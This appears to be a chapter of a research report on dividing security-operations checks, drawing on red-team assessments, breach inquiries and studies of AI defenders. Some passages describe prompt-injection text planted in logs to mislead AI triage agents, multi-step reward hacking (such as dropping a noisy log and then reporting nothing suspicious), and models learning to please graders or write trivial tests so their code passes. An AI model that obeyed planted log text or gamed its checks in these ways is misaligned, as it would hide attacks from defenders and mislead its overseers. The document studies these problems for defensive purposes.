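- an account of what the defenders noticed and did
- findings, which are weaknesses that helped the red team, and strengths that hindered it
- recommendations, most of them matched to a finding

The narrative describes the intrusion as a whole. The findings and recommendations break it into pieces that managers can assign to different teams.

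### An organisation that tested itself regularly

In 2022, CISA assessed a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. CISA (2023) describes the operator as having a mature cyber posture. The operator already ran regular security tests and strengthened its network in response. The red team found no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses and could not crack the password of any of 610 service accounts. It then sent tailored emails to seven employees, two of whom responded. From there it spread across several sites, and the operator never asked about any of the red team's activity.

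Ten of the 13 measurable events in the second phase had no reported response, including the transfer of 1 GB of mock sensitive data out of the network. In one of the other three, staff isolated a computer and sent it for forensic examination. In another, antivirus software removed a malicious file, and in the third, four employees reported the simulated ransomware. CISA summarises this as a failure to detect anything even when provoked, which slightly overstates the failures recorded in its own table.

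Most of these failures seem to have occurred within individual pieces of the work. CISA blames insufficient monitoring of computers and network traffic, so the defenders may have had little evidence to pass from one piece to the next. Checking an AI's verdicts on alerts, whether one by one or as a whole case, would not have helped much with activity that produced no alert.

### Five months inside a federal agency

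Boundaries mattered more in a 2023 assessment of a large federal agency. The red team entered one part of the network through an unpatched server and another through a phishing email, and eventually controlled both. After five months, the agency had not asked CISA about any suspicious activity and did not appear to be investigating the intrusion, although some of its tools and staff had noticed parts of it.

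| What happened | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|
| Security software quarantined several of the red team's tools, but staff did not always review its alerts | Between a tool and the analysts |
| System administrators investigated strange network behaviour for weeks without the SOC knowing | Between two teams |
| Defenders did not monitor one type of outgoing traffic because they believed the parent organisation did | Between two organisations |
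| Forensic analysts trusted file dates that the red team had altered | Inside a piece |
| A detection rule for one of the red team's remote-control tools missed the other six | Inside a piece |

The administrators' investigation is probably the clearest example of a gap. They searched for files and recorded traffic, but the red team was watching and moved its access elsewhere. CISA says the agency should have treated the investigation as evidence that the intruder was spreading, since neighbouring machines had confirmed breaches. The forensic team's report was meant to describe the whole case, but it covered the initial break-in and left out the administrators' investigation.

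The agency could establish the full extent of the intrusion only by combining records from individual computers, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins. It did this with the red team's help, over three months of regular meetings. It kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days, so some evidence from the first weeks could have been deleted before anyone looked for it.

An AI that read every alert would probably have helped with the first failure in the table. It could not have used the administrators' findings unless someone had given it access to them, and it would have had no reason to look for traffic that the agency did not record.

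### Good detection in half the network

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month assessment of another infrastructure organisation, whose defenders did considerably better in one half of the network than in the other. The red team got in through a back door that an earlier security tester had left on a web server, and immediately reported the back door. The defenders then searched their Linux machines, noticed someone using an administrator's key at unusual times, and removed the red team from all but four computers. The trusted agents eventually asked the defenders to stop so that the exercise could continue. Like the AI agents in the hunting tests, the defenders were much more effective once they had a lead.

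The defenders detected very little on the organisation's Windows machines, where the red team took control within about two weeks. Before that, security software had blocked a first break-in attempt by phishing and raised an alert, but nobody read it, so the organisation missed the warning that someone was trying to get in.

Automation may also have hidden evidence. In the second phase, the red team created local administrator accounts, and software automatically removed their administrator rights but left the accounts in place. The red team also locked out several existing administrators, whose accounts reopened within minutes. CISA found no sign that anyone had detected the new accounts or responded to the lockouts. A check that the software had corrected the settings would have passed in both cases, but an unexplained administrator account should also lead someone to ask who created it.

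### Similar attacks on two SOCs

CISA's newest report, published in August 2026, comes closer to a controlled comparison. The red teams used similar methods to assess a government organisation and a water utility at the same time.

The government organisation did not detect the intrusion. Its analysts received low- and medium-severity alerts about it, but they also had thousands of false positives, some rated more severe. Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026) quotes CISA's finding that the organisation's several SOCs did not communicate or see each other's detection tools. SOC staff also did not talk to the owners of the computer systems.

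The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that analysts dismissed a real alert on an important management server as a false positive because they could not identify the server's owner. The analysts lacked a fact that someone in the organisation presumably knew, as is also the case with many benign triggers.

At the water utility, three employees opened the red team's phishing links, and the SOC isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The trusted agents then gave the red team access to another machine to continue the exercise. From there, the red team gained control of the domain, the system that manages accounts and computers, although the defenders blocked one stolen cloud account and isolated a machine near the industrial equipment. The utility was very good at stopping initial intrusions, but this did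 not mean that it could stop an intruder already inside the network.

The comparison suggests that organisation matters a good deal, but the two organisations differ in too many ways to show how much. Starks notes that participation is voluntary and that CISA has rarely published such reports since its first in 2023. The reports are good evidence of how defences fail, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. In all five exercises described here, the red team gained control of a domain. These are not a random sample, since organisations ask for the assessments and CISA chooses which results to publish. Even if they were, the true share could plausibly be as low as 55%, because at that rate all five red teams would still succeed about 5% of the time.

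### Closing every finding

Fixing the findings of a red-team assessment one at a time can leave other routes open, because the team usually documents only the route it took. This approach is still more logical than closing alerts one at a time, because blocking any necessary step in a route blocks the whole route.

Suppose a network has three ways in, three ways to gain wider access from there and three ways to reach the most valuable data. If any of these can follow any other, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 routes. A red team uses one of them and reports three findings. After three repairs, the number of open routes depends on which weaknesses the organisation fixed:

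- the three weaknesses in the report: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes remain
- all three weaknesses at one stage: 0 × 3 × 3 = 0 routes remain

Both plans involve the same number of repairs, but the second requires someone to identify weaknesses the report doesn't mention that an intruder could use at that stage. Nobody can be sure they have found every weakness, so the second plan would probably leave some routes open too.

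CISA's red teams often had to change routes. When phishing failed at the second infrastructure organisation, they found the old back door. At the federal agency they could not get from the first part of the network into the second, so they entered the second by email.

An organisation can also mark a finding as resolved without removing the danger. At the infrastructure organisation, the security team had warned managers about outdated software on the server with the back door, and the managers accepted the risk. An outside tester then broke in through that server, which persuaded the managers to pay for a protective filter, but staff set it to monitor attacks without blocking them. CISA says the security team had no adequate process for testing whether the repair worked.

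A repair that works may still come too late. CISA told the federal agency about its unpatched server soon after breaking in. The agency took more than two weeks to apply the patch and did not thoroughly investigate the affected machines, so the red team still had access after the patch.

Findings about the boundaries between teams are harder to close than findings about missing patches. A scan can confirm that a server has the right patch. For the agency's scattered teams, CISA's recommendations include cross-training and projects between departments, but an organisation can complete both without knowing whether an administrator would now tell the SOC about strange traffic. The most direct check would be to generate some and see whether the administrator reports it.

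There is little evidence from retests. At the infrastructure organisation, someone had disabled an alert for new administrator accounts. Staff switched it on, the red team repeated the action and the alert appeared. This shows that one piece worked after the repair, but not that an analyst would have noticed the alert on an ordinary night. CISA also reports, without giving figures, that the federal agency responded faster to known techniques and detected some new ones after the joint work. None of the 2023 and 2024 reports describes a second full intrusion after the repairs.

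Repeating the same exercise would also have limited value. The federal agency's defenders were used to catching the particular methods of their own red teams, but CISA used different methods and got past nearly all of their detections. A stronger retest would use a new red team free to choose another route. That takes a long time, as the original assessments lasted three to eight months, which explains why organisations mostly test one technique at a time. CISA recommends selecting an ATT&CK technique, testing the defences against it and repeating the process for other defences.

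### One product, three percentages

MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK, has tested commercial security products in roughly this way since 2018. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE imitates known attacker groups in a controlled network and records how each product handles every sub-step of the attack. A product may miss a sub-step, record it without flagging it as malicious (which MITRE calls telemetry), or raise an alarm. The most detailed alarms identify the attacker's purpose and technique.

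Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, show how much the result depends on what one counts. After the 2020 evaluation, the security company CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps of the attack. Those steps contained 174 sub-steps, of which its product missed 22 and recorded another 88 without an alarm. The same test therefore gives three different results:

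- steps covered, by CrowdStrike's count: 20 ÷ 20 = 100%
- sub-steps recorded: 152 ÷ 174 ≈ 87%
- sub-steps that raised an alarm: 64 ÷ 174 ≈ 37%

The product could still have caught the attack despite the 37% figure, because 64 alarms give an organisation plenty of reason to investigate. MITRE also lets the attack continue in its detection tests even where a product would normally have blocked it. MITRE's separate protection tests record the step at which a product stops the attack, so they are more useful for judging whether an operation would succeed.

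A product can score close to 100% and still miss an important sub-step. Shen and colleagues drew one attack as a graph of causes and effects. In one sub-step, an ordinary Windows program loaded a malicious file and then carried out the later actions. A product that missed this sub-step would have trouble connecting those actions with the way the intruder got in. MITRE's totals count that miss the same as a miss elsewhere that would leave the rest of the graph connected.

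Products have since come much closer to full coverage. Sophos reports that its product raised alarms for 79 of 80 attacker activities in the 2024 evaluation and identified the technique in 78. Palo Alto Networks (2025) says its product identified every technique in two consecutive evaluations, without delays or configuration changes. The lack of configuration changes answers the common objection that vendors can sometimes improve a result by adjusting the product during the test. However, these results do not show how many alarms the same settings would produce in a customer's network.

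Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* argues that alarms for every technique may be undesirable, because attackers and employees do many of the same things. One technique in the evaluation was looking through files and folders. If harmless browsing matched the detection rule five times a day on each of 1,000 computers, the SOC would receive 5,000 useless alerts daily. A product could earn full marks for that sub-step while making the whole attack harder to notice, as the false positives did at the government organisation. Recording the activity for later investigation without raising an alarm would often be better, but would score lower.

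Part of the problem is how vendors use the results. MITRE says the evaluations do not rank vendors, and in 2021 the security company ESET criticised competitors for claiming to have won. Techzine reports that in 2023 CrowdStrike and Microsoft claimed 100% detection by counting recorded activity, while Palo Alto Networks claimed the same figure under a stricter definition.

The results also cover fewer vendors than before. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* counts 11 participants in the 2025 evaluation, down from 19 a year earlier. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne stayed out. Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne said they wanted to focus on other work, and both praised the evaluations.

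Step scores still show which steps a product misses, and outsiders can examine them, which is rarely possible with a SOC's own records. But they measure a product without the people who would have to read its alerts. CISA's assessments include those people, and in three of the five exercises staff failed to act on real alerts.

### Eight weeks of warnings in Ireland

Real intrusions provide a different kind of test, because nobody designed them and the attacker had no reason to stop. In May 2021, a criminal group encrypted much of the computer network of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service. The consultancy PwC investigated for the HSE's board and published its report, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE*, that December. It describes a series of warnings:

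1. On 18 March, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet.
2. On 31 March, antivirus software detected attack tools on the same computer but did not block them, because staff had set it only to monitor.
3. From 7 May, the attackers spread to servers and hospitals. Some hospitals noticed, and one contacted the HSE. HSE staff investigated and wrongly concluded that the activity had started at the hospital.
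4. On 13 May, the HSE's security supplier emailed about threats on at least 16 systems that nobody had dealt with. The security team asked colleagues to restart the servers.
5. Early on 14 May, the attackers set off the ransomware.

PwC found that these detections never led the HSE to open a cybersecurity investigation. Some of the failures occurred within individual pieces of the work, such as the antivirus setting and the mistake about the hospital. But the warnings also reached different people over six weeks, and the HSE had no single senior person responsible for cybersecurity who might have connected them. The Department of Health and one hospital acted on warnings about their own networks and prevented attacks there.

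The list makes the attack look more obvious than it was. PwC knew which warnings mattered, while HSE staff received them among other messages in a health service with more than 70,000 devices and a pandemic to manage. A fairer test of whether someone should have recognised the attack would mix these warnings with those from several uneventful weeks and give them to analysts who did not know the outcome. The supplier's email the day before the attack would probably have stood out even without hindsight, because it named 16 systems at once.

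### The alert that State Department staff kept investigating

Two years later, staff at the US State Department used a single rule, written in-house, to detect an intrusion into government email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts set up by the US government to study major incidents, described the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The rule, which staff called "Big Yellow Taxi", flagged unusual access to mailboxes using a detailed log that Microsoft then included only in a more expensive licence.

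In June 2023, the rule raised several alerts. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, so closing the alerts would have been easy to defend. Staff investigated them anyway and contacted Microsoft.

This case is a good example of one piece working as supervision in pieces would require. A narrow rule used the right record, the people who read its alerts followed them up, and a supervisor could have checked both. But successes like this one also reach the public selectively. The Board reviewed the case because the intrusion was serious, and nobody publishes an inquiry into the many suspicious mailbox alerts that analysts investigate for days and find harmless.

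The State Department could tell from its records that someone was reading its email, but not how the intruder had got access. Microsoft had to combine those records with its own to discover that the intruder was forging the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. It then found victims at 22 organisations, including more than 500 people.

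## How attackers exploit the boundaries between checks

The division of work at the HSE failed on its own, so the criminals who encrypted its network did not need to know which team received which warning. An intruder who does know how defenders divide the work can plan around it, which makes the division far more dangerous.

Suppose a SOC splits its work into separate checks and misses 1% of attacks because their traces happen to fall on both sides of a boundary. That rate assumes attackers don't know where the boundary is. Managers might accept a 1% loss in return for checks that people can keep up with, but if one attacker in ten finds the boundary and always spreads the traces across it, the SOC misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11% of attacks. Testing the division on past attacks might not reveal the problem, since few past attackers had reason to aim for that boundary.

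Attackers can learn about a defence by buying the same security products, reading publicly shared detection rules or watching the defenders from inside the network. CISA's red teams watched from inside when they read one SOC's email and, at the federal agency, moved their access as administrators investigated.

### Where the boundaries are

Many detection rules count events within a fixed period, which makes the end of the period a boundary. Microsoft (2024) describes a network of hijacked routers that attackers used for password spraying, or trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. In about 80% of cases, the network made only one attempt per account per day. It also rotated through thousands of internet addresses. Monitoring for repeated failures from one address or on one account will not detect this, according to a source quoted in *IoT Devices in Password-Spraying Botnet* (Schneier,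 2024).

The date an organisation deletes its logs is another boundary in time. Kutscher reports intrusions with BRICKSTORM malware that lasted nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep logs for 90 days, less than a quarter of that time. AI investigators also find less of the evidence when an attack is spread out. In tests by Amouyal and colleagues, the agents' searches returned 97% of the events in attacks lasting hours, but 82–86% in campaigns lasting several days. The decline is fairly small, but nobody had designed those campaigns to exploit the agents' weaknesses.

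Severity ratings create boundaries between queues. Ndichu and colleagues warn that overloaded analysts skim alerts by severity, which leaves blind spots that a sophisticated attacker can use. In CISA's 2026 exercise, the government organisation's analysts did not act on low- and medium-severity alerts about the red team.

Criminal groups that hand access to each other also benefit from severity queues. The first group often gets in with something that looks minor, such as a malicious advertisement. According to Kutscher, 30% of ransomware operations in 2025 started from an earlier compromise, up from 15% in 2024. The security company Foresite notes that the 22-second median handover is the time until the second group gains access, not until it starts using that access. A SOC may still treat the two groups' activity as unrelated cases and consider the first one trivial. This division of work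 can confuse defenders even though the groups probably specialise more for business reasons.

The evidence of intent is stronger at the boundaries between security tools. Kutscher describes espionage groups that deliberately target routers and remote-access devices, which usually cannot run the software that monitors ordinary computers. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) covers more than 750 serious incidents, 87% of which involved more than one attack surface. An organisation that assigns each surface to a different tool or team will therefore have to combine evidence from them in most serious cases. The figure does not show that the attackers chose their routes to exploit this division.

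Records of one person's activity are harder to link in the cloud than on a company's own computers. A user may log in, take on a role and receive a temporary credential, and the log attributes the user's actions to that credential. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) explain in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that grouping records by credential splits one intruder's campaign into a separate case for each session. Grouping by network address can wrongly merge the activity of unrelated users who share an address. Manivannan and Alharthi group records by a combination of identity, credential, address and the resource used.

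Often nobody is responsible for combining evidence from different organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into one software supplier and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Each customer could see at most its own part of the theft. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers using AI who divided an operation into small requests that each looked innocent to the model.

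### Thirty days just under the limit

If k separate checks each raise an alarm only at a threshold t, an intruder can accumulate almost k × t without triggering any of them. Suppose a SOC investigates any account that sends more than 1 GB out of the network in a day. An intruder can send out almost 30 GB through one account over 30 days. With five accounts, there are 30 × 5 = 150 separate daily checks, and the intruder can send out almost 150 GB.

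A second limit on the running total helps a good deal. Suppose an account normally sends 0.2 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 0.25 GB, and the days are independent. The daily limit is then 3.2 standard deviations above average. The same margin gives a much tighter limit for a month, because high and low days partly cancel:

- average over 30 days: 30 × 0.2 = 6 GB
- standard deviation over 30 days: 0.25 × √30 ≈ 1.4 GB
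- limit at 3.2 standard deviations: about 10.4 GB

An intruder who tops up each day's traffic to just under 1 GB would exceed the monthly limit on the sixth day. An intruder who knew both limits could steal about 4.4 GB a month through the account, down from 24 GB. Real traffic is less regular because people send large files at the end of a quarter, so the monthly limit would have to be looser.

As with other pooled evidence, adding up traffic across accounts is less useful unless the SOC knows which accounts to add. If the company has 1,000 such accounts, their combined daily traffic has a standard deviation of about 8 GB. An intruder who steals a total of 4 GB a day through five of them would raise the daily total by only about half a standard deviation.

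### Assigning cases at random

A SOC can also make its boundaries unpredictable. Suppose two steps of an attack are incriminating only when seen together, and ten reviewers share the work. If the SOC always divides cases by department, an intruder who knows this can take each step in a different department, and no reviewer will see both. If the SOC assigns cases at random, the same reviewer gets both steps 10% of the time, whatever the intruder does. Over twenty independent assignments, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

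The result depends heavily on how many steps a reviewer needs to see and on whether the reviewer notices the connection:

| What has to happen | One assignment | Twenty assignments |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer gets both of two steps | 10% | 88% |
| The same, and the reviewer notices half the time | 5% | 64% |
| One reviewer gets all of three steps | 1% | 18% |
| One reviewer gets at least two of five steps | 70% | Almost 100% |

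The last row is encouraging for the invented intrusion only if two of the intrusion's five steps are enough to raise suspicion. The login and the mail rule might be enough, but the login and the shortened backup period probably are not.

If an attacker repeats the same two steps every day, the SOC gets the twenty assignments without extra reviewing. If the attacker takes each step only once, the SOC has to reassign the old cases, and reviewers read everything twenty times. With one reassignment a day this takes twenty days, and many intruders need less than an hour to spread. Reviewers also lose the familiarity that comes from always watching the same department, which is often how they recognize that an event is harmless.

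A planned overlap requires less reading than random assignment. The SOC could split the events at random into five groups and give each of ten reviewers a different pair of groups. Every two events would then reach at least one reviewer together, and each event would be read only four times. The number of comparisons falls much less. With 1,000 events, each reviewer would have 400 events and 79,800 possible pairs of events to consider, or 798,000 across the team, compared with 990,000 for twenty random assignments. People cannot compare that many pairs, so software would have to suggest the promising ones. If three steps of an attack landed in three different groups, no reviewer would see all three together.

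### Detectors that face an adaptive attacker

Researchers have tested adaptive attackers mostly against automatic detectors rather than teams of reviewers. Many of these detectors use provenance graphs. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual computers, cites one study in which attacks that imitated normal behaviour evaded every graph-based detector tested and still achieved the same results. In another study, small changes to an attack let it evade many publicly shared detection rules.

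Attackers can hide an attack by surrounding it with ordinary activity. Suppose ten of the twenty actions around a program are suspicious. If the attacker adds 980 harmless actions, the suspicious share falls from 50% to 1%, and a detector that relies on a summary of those actions can miss the attack. *Marlin* (2024) notes that this is not always easy to do in a real attack, but that it almost guarantees complete evasion when attackers manage it.

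Newer detectors resist these attacks better. R-CAID links each event to its root cause, which padding does not change. Ndichu and colleagues report its AUC as 0.99 normally and 0.94 under attack. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack item above a random harmless one, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 1% to 6%. *ProvAgent* (2026) learns what is normal for each identity, so harmless activity that is unusual for an identity makes that identity look more suspicious. Its performance stayed stable under a published imitation attack.

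That attack had already worked against several older detectors, and the test does not show how ProvAgent would perform against an attacker who had studied it. *IDSMorph* (2026) is more explicit about this limit. Its detector of malicious traffic lost less than three points of performance when attackers imitated both the content of normal traffic and the way people use services, but the paper warns that imitating every observed use of a service can remove the evidence. Working SOCs may be more vulnerable than the laboratory results suggest, because Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of alert filtering in production seldom report common defences against such attacks.

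All these imitation attacks leave the records accurate, so a reviewer who sees the whole case may still recognise the attack. *SoK* distinguishes them from attacks that delete or back-date records, as CISA's red team did when it back-dated files at the federal agency. Even a reviewer who sees the whole case can miss those attacks, unless the case includes records that the intruder could not reach.

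### Text in the logs that misleads AI agents

An intruder can write some of the evidence, because logs record web addresses, attempted usernames and other text exactly as an outsider sent them. An AI that reads the log may treat that text as an instruction or a trusted note. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text that an AI reads as data changes its behaviour.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added four kinds of misleading text to simulated attack logs and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, label the logs, summarise them or recommend a response. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the manipulation worked 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence, which limited the model to fixed forms of answer. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled benign, but false claims of authority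 did so 68% of the time without defences.

Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated a log's structure succeeded in 96% of cases without defences and in 38% with the defence that was strongest on average. In the undefended summaries, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but it never explicitly called the attack benign. A supervisor who checked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures, and one who read only the summary would have had little reason to object.

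The same text can reach several agents. In AIDA, the triage system that Tsegai and colleagues built, all three agents read the same evidence. Suppose a misleading line fools each agent 11.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, it would fool all three in only 0.16% of cases (0.118 cubed). If whatever fools one fools the others, the figure is 11.8%, and the second and third agents add no protection. Pandey and Bhujang tested one model on its own, so the true figure for a team is unknown, but for agents built on the same model it is probably closer to 11.8% than to 0.16%. *AgentCanary* (2026) warns that an attacker who poisons a shared document or web page once may affect several agents.

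Better log handling can help. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which planted telemetry led AI agents to compromise the IT systems they ran. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating fields the cloud provider writes from fields whose values an outsider can choose, and marking the outsider's text as data. Their prototype groups events using only the provider's fields but does not yet have the other protections.

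*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends comparing different signals and taking independent measurements. One agent might judge a case without reading any text that an outsider wrote, which would make its errors more independent of the other agents' errors. But it would miss some attacks, since the malicious part of a web request is often in the text itself.

### What evasion costs the attacker

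Staying under every threshold is slow, which is the best argument that separate checks remain useful against an intruder who knows about them. Under the daily limit in the earlier example, stealing a terabyte through ten accounts would take about 125 days, and adding the monthly limit would stretch that to nearly two years. Anthropic describes criminals who took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, and another breach that went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Limits like these would have forced these thieves to slow down or risk setting off an alarm. Similarly, password sprayers who try each account once a day get only 365 guesses a year at each account's password.

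Time also gives defenders more chances to discover an intruder. If the chance of discovery by other means is 1% each day, the chance over 125 days is 1 − 0.99^125, or about 72%. In 2004, *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* argued that the large number of telltale sequences in an intrusion discourages imitation, because the attacker must hide all of them. If an attacker can hide each of ten traces 90% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, all ten stay hidden only 35% of the time. But a trace left exposed helps defenders only if someone acts on it.

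Some attackers have time to wait. In Kutscher's figures, the median time before detection was 122 days for espionage, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Thresholds therefore probably constrain criminals who want quick money more than they constrain spies.

AI is also making some kinds of evasion easier. Anthropic describes an espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until they did not. A new detection used to slow such a group down, but now the group can, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can respond. This mainly weakens checks that recognise particular tools, because an AI can rewrite a program overnight. It cannot speed up a theft that relies on moving a terabyte in small daily portions, but it can run many such thefts at once, so attackers may find it easier to be patient.

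Decoys avoid the threshold problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. Any contact can trigger an alert, so an intruder cannot avoid detection by spreading the activity over more days or accounts. Manivannan and Alharthi placed a decoy in cloud storage and had an AI agent investigate each contact with it. The agent fully reconstructed nine of ten test scenarios, but the study did not compare it with any other system and tested only one storage service. Decoys detect only intruders who touch them, so defenders have to place them where an intruder is likely to look and keep their locations secret.

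## Training AI defenders on feedback about single steps

Attackers adapt to the way a SOC divides its checks, and an AI trained on those checks will adapt to them too. In reinforcement learning, developers let an AI act, score its actions with a number called a reward, and adjust the AI so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the reward is a checker's approval of each piece of work, the AI may learn to defend the network or only to do what checkers approve, and it is hard to tell which as long as the checkers are right.

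### Two rewards for the same intrusion

Process feedback scores single steps, and outcome feedback scores the final result. Suppose an AI gives a verdict on each of the five traces in the invented intrusion. Simple versions of the two rewards would be:

- process feedback: R = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅, where each c is 1 if a checker approves that verdict and 0 otherwise
- outcome feedback: R = 1 if the AI's decision on the whole case is right and 0 if it is wrong

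If each checker sees one trace and accepts its usual innocent explanation, an AI that closes all five traces gets 5 points from process feedback. An AI that links the traces and escalates the last two, the new connection and the backup change, gets only 3, because the checkers who see those two find no reason for alarm. Training on process feedback would therefore favour the first AI, which is the worse defender. Outcome feedback gives the first AI 0 points and the second 1.

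But outcome feedback works only if somebody discovers the intrusion. Otherwise the records show a harmless case, and the AI that closed it earns the point. Because attacks are so rare, an AI could also earn nearly every point by closing every case. When the AI misses an attack, the score doesn't show which of the five verdicts was wrong.

A checker could also score each verdict while looking at the whole case. That is still process feedback, but it requires the whole-case check that supervision in pieces is meant to replace.

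### Whether step feedback is necessary

Early evidence for process feedback came from mathematics. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment in which Lightman and colleagues trained an AI to judge another AI's solutions. Training the judge on human ratings of each step improved performance by about 8% compared with training it on final answers. Mathematics suits this method because a correct step stays correct.

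Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome feedback is not fundamentally harder to learn from if the data covers enough situations. Their method uses the total scores of recorded cases to estimate what each step contributed, then trains on those estimates. The resulting error in predicting an AI's total reward is at most proportional to:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) ÷ n)

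Here H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded cases, N the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, defined as the largest ratio between how often the newly trained AI takes an action in some situation and how often the recorded AI did so. To keep the error constant, n has to grow in proportion to H³ × C, so if C stays the same, an investigation of 50 steps needs about 1,000 times as many cases as one of five. This is much slower than the exponential growth implied by a simpler analysis.

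Network defence may not meet the theorem's assumptions. If the new AI reaches a situation missing from the records, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that the environment still behaves as it did in the recorded cases, but an intruder can change methods. The process feedback in the comparison is each step's true reward, whereas a checker who sees one piece can only judge it, and that judgment may be wrong in the same way every time.

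Jia and colleagues also show how to derive step feedback from outcomes, which requires a simulator or something similar. Developers replay a case many times from the same point and compare the average result after a given action with the average when the AI acts as usual. The difference, called the advantage, can serve as the reward for that action. In the invented intrusion, escalating the new connection would score well if it led to catching the intruder, even though someone who saw only the connection would not approve the escalation.

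### MONA: approval without the consequences

Rewarding a step for what follows can also teach an AI to cheat over several steps. Suppose an AI defender stops collecting a noisy log, then reports that the remaining logs show nothing suspicious. Each step could pass a check, but dropping the log makes it easier to report that nothing is wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

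MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, removes the incentive by changing what the AI maximises at each step. For the first step, the two quantities are:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …
- MONA: r₁ + A₁

Each r is the reward for one step, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the first step will be later. Under MONA, an AI gains nothing at the first step from making the second one easier to pass, unless the overseer thinks the first step is a good idea. The overseer must not base approval on what actually happened next, which rules out the advantage method above. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step reward hacking could return.

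In one experiment, an AI wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the AI learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so a trivial program could pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did much better on a separate set of good tests. The result held across ten training runs per method, but the task had only two steps and the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is now old.

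The ordinary AI in that experiment also received a reward at each step, so step feedback by itself did not prevent the cheating. MONA worked because it stopped later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. It does not help with single-step reward hacking, such as closing one alert with a persuasive but false explanation.

The drawback of MONA is that the AI won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder. They think the risks of today's systems are too limited to justify this drawback and do not recommend MONA for them yet. The drawback could be serious in threat hunting, since a hunter often follows a hunch that looks unpromising to anyone else. MONA also needs an overseer who can judge how a step will help the rest of the case, which is hard for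 a checker who sees only one piece.

### Models that learn to please their grader

An AI can also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a programming task they could complete only by breaking a promise.

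| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later versions also sided with the grader against users or developers more often on average across 14 coding tests, although the strength of the trend varied by test. Training that taught another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

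None of these tasks involved network defence, and the study did not compare process with outcome feedback. An AI can learn to please either kind of grader, but isolated checkers may be easier to please because each sees so little. A defender that had learned this would build an excellent-looking record by closing alerts with whatever explanation the checker tends to accept.

Højmark and colleagues explain why more checks of the same kind may not help. An AI that aims to defend well and one that aims for approval behave identically whenever the checker approves of good defence, so training does not penalise approval-seeking in those cases. A correction that changes only the AI's beliefs about what checkers want in one situation may not carry over well to others. Planted attacks could expose the difference, but only if the AI cannot recognise them as tests.

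### The CAGE challenges

Most experiments on training AI defenders use simulators, since an untrained defender's mistakes could damage a working network. The best-known simulated contests are the CAGE challenges, organised by a research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. In the early challenges, one defender faced one attacker at a time. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that CAGE 2 added up a defender's rewards against three attackers in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps. It also describes how the winner of the first challenge divided the work. The winner's developers trained a separate policy, or rule for choosing actions, against each of two attackers, and a third policy to choose between those two policies.

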